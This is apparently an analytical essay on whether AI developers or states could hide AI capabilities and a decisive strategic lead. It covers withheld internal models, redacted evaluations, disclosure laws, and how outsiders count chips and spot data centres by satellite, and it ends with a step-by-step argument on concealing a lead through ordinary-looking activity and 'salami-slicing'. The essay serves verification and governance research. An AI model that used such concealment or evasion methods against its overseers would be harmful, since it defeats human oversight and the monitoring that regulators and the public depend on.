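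A small nuclear programme is easier to hide but takes longer to produce a useful arsenal, which may prolong the period of vulnerability. The Manhattan Project instead built enormous plants and had a bomb within about three years of the army taking charge. This was possible because it had wartime government funding and its main enemies could not reach the plants. Tirpitz's fleet needed about two decades, and foreign attachés could watch the ships under construction.

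Political protection probably mattered at least as much as concealment. Pakistan built its bomb while the United States needed its help against the Soviets in Afghanistan, and China shielded North Korea. Even South Africa may have succeeded partly because the United States did not strongly oppose its weapons programme, despite suspecting it since the 1970s. According to MIT, a South African minister told American leaders in 1981 about the country's expanding nuclear "capacities". The United States lacked concrete information, but it also valued South Africa as an opponent of the Soviet Union and had little desire to attack it.

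An ally can also make hiding harder. The United States had an informant in Taiwan's nuclear programme and told Taiwan to stop. Taiwan could not easily refuse because it relied on the United States for its defence.

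## What AI developers disclose and what they withhold

AI companies often use their best models for months before customers can, and they never offer some of them to the public. They publish a good deal about how capable these models are but much less about how they built them. Nothing public shows that any company has understated its strength to avoid provoking a rival or a government. The closest case is a sentence about research speed that Anthropic, a leading American developer, published in August 2026. An outside evaluator challenged it within three months.

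### Models that only employees use

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 but withheld another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney use this example in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) to show how far internal models had moved ahead of released ones. They expected the gap to widen as models got better at research, because a company has little reason to sell competitors a tool that would help them catch up. Google's engineers already had a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that nobody outside the company could use.

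It is hard to say how much outsiders miss. *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, gives an estimate from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Buck's median guess is that seeing 2.5 months into the future would teach him as much as a job at a leading AI company, and company staff he asked gave similar answers. But he knows many people in the industry and hears its gossip, so most outsiders are probably further behind. He was counting only information that would help him make AI safer, so his guess does not measure the size of a company's lead.

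Developers kept some earlier advances secret for longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method behind o1. If so, a developer can have a lead without realising it.

Buck and Anders thought the gap had narrowed since then because competition was forcing companies to release models quickly. Even when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, the company published the model's test results a month after staff began using it. Buck and Anders expected the gap to widen if one company pulled well ahead, since that company would be under less pressure to release models quickly.

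Anthropic has slowed its releases, though it gives a different reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Outsiders see less of a company's progress during such a pause, whatever the reason.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best outside look at a developer's internal progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

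METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is an index of many benchmarks, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

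Readers can't check most of METR's findings. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

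These redactions hide Anthropic's methods more than its strength. A competitor that read the assessment learned that Anthropic was speeding up and roughly by how much, but not how to do the same. The United States treated its stealth aircraft similarly in the 1980s. Anthropic could not edit METR's conclusions, but it could have refused to let METR in, as a company that wanted to look weak would have done.

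The arrangement still gave Anthropic some influence. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR admits that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

Internal models also changed how the trend looked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included. British analysts in 1934 had similar trouble judging how fast the German air force would grow. In the AI case, though, adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9,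 well within the margin of error.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

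METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know about.

A twofold speedup mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early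 warning threshold.

Anthropic had a possible motive for choosing the lower number that had nothing to do with rivals, since crossing the threshold would have brought more scrutiny and awkward questions about whether to slow down. Ordinary caution about an uncertain estimate would also explain the wording. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, for a related weakness. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research. Two reports that erred in the same direction look more like a pattern than an isolated mistake, but they don't show what caused it.

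If this was concealment, it didn't last. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

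Even an accurate statement that progress has doubled in speed can lead outsiders to underestimate how much researchers' labour has sped up. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, points out that progress depends on both better software and more training compute. If growth in compute has not sped up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software gain, or four to nine times. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, though they voted with emoji and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

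### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

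In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered his remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The October report and the interview may both be accurate. AI could be doing a large share of the work while overall progress stays steady, if each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The pace may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts. Another possibility is that the interview exaggerated, since the report described a measured trend, whereas the head of a lab has an incentive to sound impressive. A suspicious reader could instead conclude that the report understated progress and the interview accidentally revealed it. Without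 an outside assessment like METR's, nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right.

### Reasons to show strength

AI companies depend on publicity even more than Tirpitz did. They have to keep persuading investors to pay for chips, customers to choose their products and scarce researchers to join them, and a secret lead doesn't help with any of this.

OpenAI made the most striking display of strength on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mathematicians could check the proofs, so the display was not a bluff like the German air force's fly-pasts. It showed competitors and foreign governments that OpenAI had a stronger model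 than the ones it was selling.

OpenAI went further and published part of its training record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The record covers pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

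Anthropic had shown METR data on its own pretraining and then redacted the key intermediate measures that METR saw. In the same month, OpenAI published similar information. Both are American companies facing the same foreign rivals, so if publishing such figures seemed likely to provoke China or the US government, OpenAI should have worried about it too. The companies seem more likely to have disagreed about how much a competitor could learn from the figures, although OpenAI may simply be less cautious.

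Anthropic also advertises its productivity, reporting in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the company's code statistics to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Still, the German army saw a similar risk that outsiders would draw inferences from its published officer lists.

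Some figures that AI developers publish may be exaggerated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a survey result in Anthropic's documentation, asking what question staff were given and how long they spent answering it. The full title adds that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten the writer's estimate of the time until very powerful AI. A rival that relied on Anthropic's publicity could therefore overestimate the company as easily as underestimate it.

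### The cryptography findings

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. They told the US government but not the public. This is the clearest known case of AI developers holding back a dangerous capability. The news came out in pieces over a few days in December.

On 2 December three federal bodies announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes for the government. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the official warnings were hard to reconcile, because the joint statement reported no immediate and widespread threat while a separate NSA notice that day described a significant one.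 Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to newer encryption, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #197* (2026).

The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request came before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the situation to a "secret regulatory regime". The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

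On 5 December the companies confirmed the findings were theirs. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines, so outsiders have only the companies' phrase "recent months" to judge how long the findings were kept secret.

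A new way to break widely used codes is an almost ideal capability to keep secret, because it loses most of its value once people change their codes. A government that wanted to exploit it would keep quiet, as Britain did about the German messages it was reading. The American government instead told everyone, including its rivals, to switch to encryption without the same weaknesses. Messages that someone has already recorded remain vulnerable, so the findings may keep some intelligence value, but the government gave up much of the rest by issuing the warning.

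Withholding the methods gives defenders time to switch algorithms before attackers can use the same weaknesses. This secrecy may not work for long. Foreign researchers now know that there is something to find, and the companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Flyorov worked out roughly the same thing from the silence of American physics journals. The statement also left the public guessing because it named no algorithm, and by that Saturday afternoon bitcoin, which depends on cryptographic signatures, was more than 25 per cent below its price at Tuesday's close.

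The episode may make companies less open with the government next time. If the reports are right, two companies told officials about a discovery, and officials then asked them to pause the research. The companies announced no pause and publicly defended such research, so the request probably did them little harm, but another developer might report less or report later.

### What developers have to disclose

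Several laws and commitments now require developers to disclose some information about their internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the American and European rules as of January 2026. The table combines its findings with two other sources of disclosure.

| Rule | What developers must do | Main weakness for internal models |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use every quarter, and report incidents within 15 days | Key terms such as "extensively" used have no definition |
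| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Register, send similar summaries and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Registration identifies developers, not their internal models |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Write a detailed report on each powerful general-purpose model they put on the market | For models they only use themselves, the main document is a general safety framework |
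| US securities law | Tell investors about material risks before selling shares to the public | Only some developers are selling shares, and they draft the disclosures themselves |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December | It is voluntary, and standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its dates come from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), and the New York dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

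Kwon and Casper identify three gaps. The first is that a rule may not make clear whether it covers a model that never leaves the company. The EU AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A model that helps design its successor might or might not be exempt. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have a bigger gap, because regulators could enforce it only after a company released a system to outsiders.

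The rules also tend to be written as if a model has a release date and changes little afterward, but a company can keep changing an internal model and connecting it to other systems. California and New York require quarterly summaries but don't specify which changes require a new summary before the next one is due. In Europe, developers decide whether a change is important enough to reassess the model.

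The third gap matters most for hidden strength. Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all test a model once it is released, but they can't test one that a company keeps internal. Regulators therefore learn mainly what the company chooses to tell them. Under the federal proposal they could demand code and data, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data.

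Even so, the laws make hiding a capability riskier. A developer hiding a major capability from California would have to leave it out of a required summary, and any employee could notice the omission. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but according to Kwon and Casper, the New York law does not.

These rules give foreign rivals very little information directly, because developers share the most sensitive material with officials in confidence. Securities filings are the exception because anyone can read them. Anthropic used one to announce that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

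### Why they withhold things

The developers' stated reasons fit most of what they have withheld. Anthropic's redactions protect methods that competitors could copy. Its pause on general releases is meant to prevent misuse, and the secrecy about cryptography to stop attackers. Theft is also a risk. Acharya and Delaney report that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

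These motives overlap with the wish to avoid counterbalancing. Chinese companies are among the "other AI developers" that Anthropic does not want to help, and keeping a method secret slows imitation whether the purpose is to protect profits or a national lead. But secrecy doesn't make a rival less alarmed. In September, according to Brinsa, Amodei said his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. A company trying to look harmless would be unlikely to draw attention to the development most likely to worry its rivals, although a sceptic could say such warnings are also good advertising.

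Evidence of the more specific motive would be an internal instruction to understate a model's abilities so that a competitor or government would not react, or a false statement about capability with no better explanation. Neither has surfaced, but that is only weak evidence that no such instruction exists, since the best evidence of Hitler's reasoning was also secret at the time. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted assessment, which would show what the company removed but not necessarily why.

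If an American developer starts to hide its strength, its first concern may well be its own government rather than China's. Washington can restrict its research, delay its releases or take control of its most sensitive work long before a foreign state could catch up. General Groves had a similar worry about Congress while he was directing the atomic bomb project.

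## What rivals can detect from outside

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a large AI project has, because the biggest projects need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can tell much less about how capable the project's models are. In 2025 China surprised many foreigners with a cheaply trained AI model and a prototype chipmaking machine, and neither needed a conspicuous new site.

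Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images, building permits and company statements, as its *Methodology* describes. Others come from researchers who study how countries could check that a rival was keeping to an AI treaty. Both usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the performance of the chips in question. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they don't publish it.

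### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so production is fairly easy to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and that only three firms produce the high-speed memory these chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Anyone who wanted a very large number of chips would have to place orders that several of these companies could see.

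Sales are harder to count. The totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). They are accurate enough to compare countries when the gap is large. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Even if the true gap were a third of that, Nvidia would still produce about eight times as much as Huawei.

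But a country can use chips it doesn't own. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but don't know how much compute it rents from cloud companies. If the companies track this, they don't publish the figure or, as far as the writer knows, share it with the US government. A Chinese model could therefore be training in an American data centre on compute that isn't counted in any estimate of China's total.

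### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Koopmanschap and Barten use chip counts to put a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. They start with an estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A secret cluster built from those chips could therefore have at most about a million.

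This limit is only as accurate as the production total. A 5 per cent error in that total would amount to a million chips, the same number that are missing.

The calculation also treats a chip as accounted for once its owner is known, even if investigators don't know where it is or what it is being used for. The sites Epoch AI had located held only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. Most of the others were probably in ordinary data centres that nobody had yet identified. But the limit applies only to chips without a known owner, so a well-known company could still be running a secret project on chips that investigators have already counted.

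In other ways the limit is far too high. One owner could reach it only by holding every missing chip and putting them all in one cluster, but many of the chips probably belong to small firms and universities. A million H100s would also need about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding even a tenth as many would be difficult, though they don't rule it out.

### Reading the roofs

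AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It estimates how much heat the cooling units can remove, and from that how much power the computers could be using and how many chips that power could run.

The power estimates are fairly accurate. Seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI believes its estimates of computing power capacity fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. It makes larger mistakes when it misidentifies equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic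 for a building of that size.

Outsiders can follow the growth of a data center such as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a September 2025 image showing 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX later told investors that its first cluster there had about 110,000 processors and used about 210 MW. By June 2026 the site's estimated capacity was 946 MW, four times as much as in October 2025, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

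Colossus 2 was an easy case because SpaceX published figures that analysts could check against the images. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was harder to assess. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had so few cooling towers that it probably didn't house powerful AI chips. The other two had four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower suggested that one building was running, and in another image the fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant they were turning.

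According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, three of the site's four buildings seemed to be in use, with a capacity of 170 MW. Cottier and Bye could not see the chips inside, so they inferred the types from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after they were sold. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

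To estimate a site's computing power from its electricity use, an observer also needs to know which chips it contains. On these estimates, Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent and Horinger uses about 2.1. An observer who assumed that Horinger had the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity, at about 200,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese project is also easier to spot, since it needs about two and a half times as much power and cooling for the same compute.

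Estimates of a data center's computing capacity can change a lot even when the buildings do not. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because the analysts had revised their view of which chips were inside. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 MW to 197 MW.

A rival can do this kind of work without its own satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that the firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a similar model of data centres. But in early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, and thought the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. It says it may miss many sites below 100 MW.

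### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine what distinguishes a data centre from an ordinary building as the data centre gets smaller. By their figures, a site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 MW. The table gives their account of sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
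| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good, and still fairly good if the owner tries to hide it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this size | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Very low |

The 10,000 threshold comes from one piece of open research. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images, and it recognised every example above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and an intelligence agency with better images and more analysts might do better.

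There are also many more possible sites at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. An agency could investigate each of these. Above 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, as well as millions of other businesses that use about as much electricity.

Electricity records are of limited use in finding AI data centres, because smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also use a steady amount of power day and night. The US government has identified 137 bitcoin-mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A foreign rival would also need the local electricity company's cooperation, or a spy inside it, to see the records. Surveillance aircraft need access to the country's airspace, whereas satellites can pass over without permission.

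The difficulty of detecting smaller sites hardly matters for a project that tries to lead through scale. A site with 10,000 H100s has less than 1 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, so a competitor to Colossus 2 would be far larger than the sites that are hard to detect. The difficulty matters more if researchers learn to train dangerous models with much less compute, the trend that most worries Koopmanschap and Barten.

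Developers can also split a training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give this as one reason to track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Chip tracking works best when inspectors can visit known sites and count the chips, but a rival is unlikely to have such inspectors without an agreement.

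### Staff and leaks

People who work on a project know what its chips are for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for large projects, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The other three are security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Each layer could check compliance by itself if fully implemented, and together they would compensate for each other's weaknesses.

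Without a treaty, a rival could not use most of this. The technical layers require access to data centres and, in many cases, equipment that nobody has yet built or tested. Intelligence work is the only layer that Baker and colleagues describe as possibly feasible for a country acting alone. They treat satellite images and public information only as less robust supplements, because a building's exterior doesn't show whether the computers inside are being used in line with an agreement.

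Staff movements can also be informative, especially when many specialists in one field leave their jobs at about the same time. But of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work, while six include satellites. Researchers often change jobs for ordinary reasons, so most moves are probably hard to interpret.

Leaks can give more detail than satellites. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, talks about its computing infrastructure, how it trains its models and how Huawei's hardware compares with Nvidia's, none of which a satellite could have shown. But a rival can't count on a leak arriving in time, and has to decide whether to believe one that does. The Soviets worried about whether to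 trust the American bomb design they had obtained until a second spy also supplied it.

### Capacity and capability

Knowing how much compute a developer has is a bit like knowing a navy's tonnage. Compute limits what the developer can do, but the results also depend on how well the developer uses it.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. If researchers using Horinger discovered a training method that needed a fourteenth as much compute, they could in principle match what others achieved using all of Colossus 2 and the older method. The roofs at Horinger would look the same, and the discovery might exist only as code and a few people's knowledge of why it worked.

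The speed of improvement can also change without a visible cause. Outsiders know that OpenAI's pretraining recently accelerated only because the company chose to publish its record. Someone watching only its data centres would have seen them grow quickly, but could not have worked out that the models were learning so much more efficiently.

Outsiders also can't see what a data centre is being used for. A company might serve customers one month and use the same chips for its own research the next. Colossus 2 already has three users: SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI says it sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are often secret. A very large shift towards internal research would probably have side effects, such as slower service or less revenue, but a chip shortage would have similar effects.

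This uncertainty can lead observers to overestimate or underestimate a rival. A site with idle chips, bad software or an unsuccessful training run looks as impressive from above as one that is about to produce the world's best model. The British had a better view of German bombers in the 1930s but still misjudged what those bombers could do.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 modified to comply with American export rules. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released that July, and V3 matched or beat it on many tests. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, V3's chips would have drawn about 2 MW, well below the size that satellites can reliably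 find.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors doubted that AI companies would need as many chips as expected.

DeepSeek had published its report on V3 a month before the shares fell, and specialists had been discussing it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued at the time that V3 was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company had got there first. If he was right, observers could have predicted that someone would soon train such a model cheaply, but they could not have identified the company by counting chips.

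The low cost also misled people about DeepSeek's resources. As DeepSeek stated in the report, the figure covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, so anyone who took the 2,048 chips for DeepSeek's whole stock would have greatly underestimated it. But even an accurate count of all its chips would have given little idea of how good R1 would be.

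### The lithography prototype

The second surprise concerned chipmaking machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in Shenzhen early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In April 2025, when the prototype apparently already existed, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

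China deliberately kept the machine secret. Reuters reported that some recruits worked under false names, so this is a clearer case of hiding strength than DeepSeek's models. The public learned of the machine from people who knew about the project, though Western governments may have known earlier. ASML's chief executive may still prove right about how long China needs, because a prototype that produces light is far from a machine that makes chips reliably and cheaply.

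If a Chinese EUV machine worked well, rivals would eventually be able to tell from the number of chips China made. Huawei would sell more and better chips, and new data centres would need cooling towers. But these signs would appear years after the prototype, when the United States and its allies might no longer be able to slow the project by restricting a few essential parts.

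## Could an AI leader hide a decisive lead? The argument step by step

A rival can count an AI leader's data centres and still not know how good its models are. For the leader to build a decisive lead behind that uncertainty, five things would have to be true:

1. A lead in AI can become decisive.
2. While the lead grows, the leader's activity can pass for ordinary business.
3. The leader can keep the secret from spies, from its own staff and, if it is a company, from its own government.
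4. Rivals will neither work out that the lead exists nor act because they suspect it.
5. The leader can turn the lead into power before anyone discovers and stops it.

If the five claims were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 8 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about a third. But the claims aren't independent, because very fast progress would make almost all of them more likely.

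### Can a lead in AI become decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage, technological or otherwise, big enough for "complete world domination". He thought a single project was most likely to get one if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, since nobody else would have time to catch up.

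Most versions of the argument rely on AI that does AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that if this made progress ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A competitor that started a few months behind could then fall years behind, measured at the old pace. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim, comparing the military advantage from superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) to that from nuclear weapons.

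It is less clear that slower progress could produce a decisive lead. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could still gain a decisive advantage. He later found an important flaw in one of his key arguments and offered a better version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its abilities jumped quickly and surprised most of the world. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two reasons to agree with him: if a lead grows gradually, the losing states can see where the race is heading and intervene, and the new methods are likely to spread across borders anyway.

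Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and much stronger conventional forces, but can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough. He also said that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. In Perry World House's collection, Fearon argues that AI won't make such an attack reliable, because nobody can test it on the real target and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its computers from outside networks.

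An AI leader might be able to disable a rival's nuclear forces without destroying the weapons. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think the most plausible approach may be a cyberattack on the networks that connect political leaders to their nuclear forces, and an AI might also invent a new method. But the AI leader would be using the method for the first time, and if it failed, retaliation could destroy the AI leader's own cities. A lead could therefore be decisive against most countries long before it was decisive against China, Russia or the United States.

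### Passing for ordinary business

Hiding a growing lead behind normal commercial activity is probably the easiest part. The leading AI companies already use better models than they sell, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a data centre's work is research. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney adds that a leader could expand its compute and training runs in steps too small to alarm anyone ("salami-slicing").

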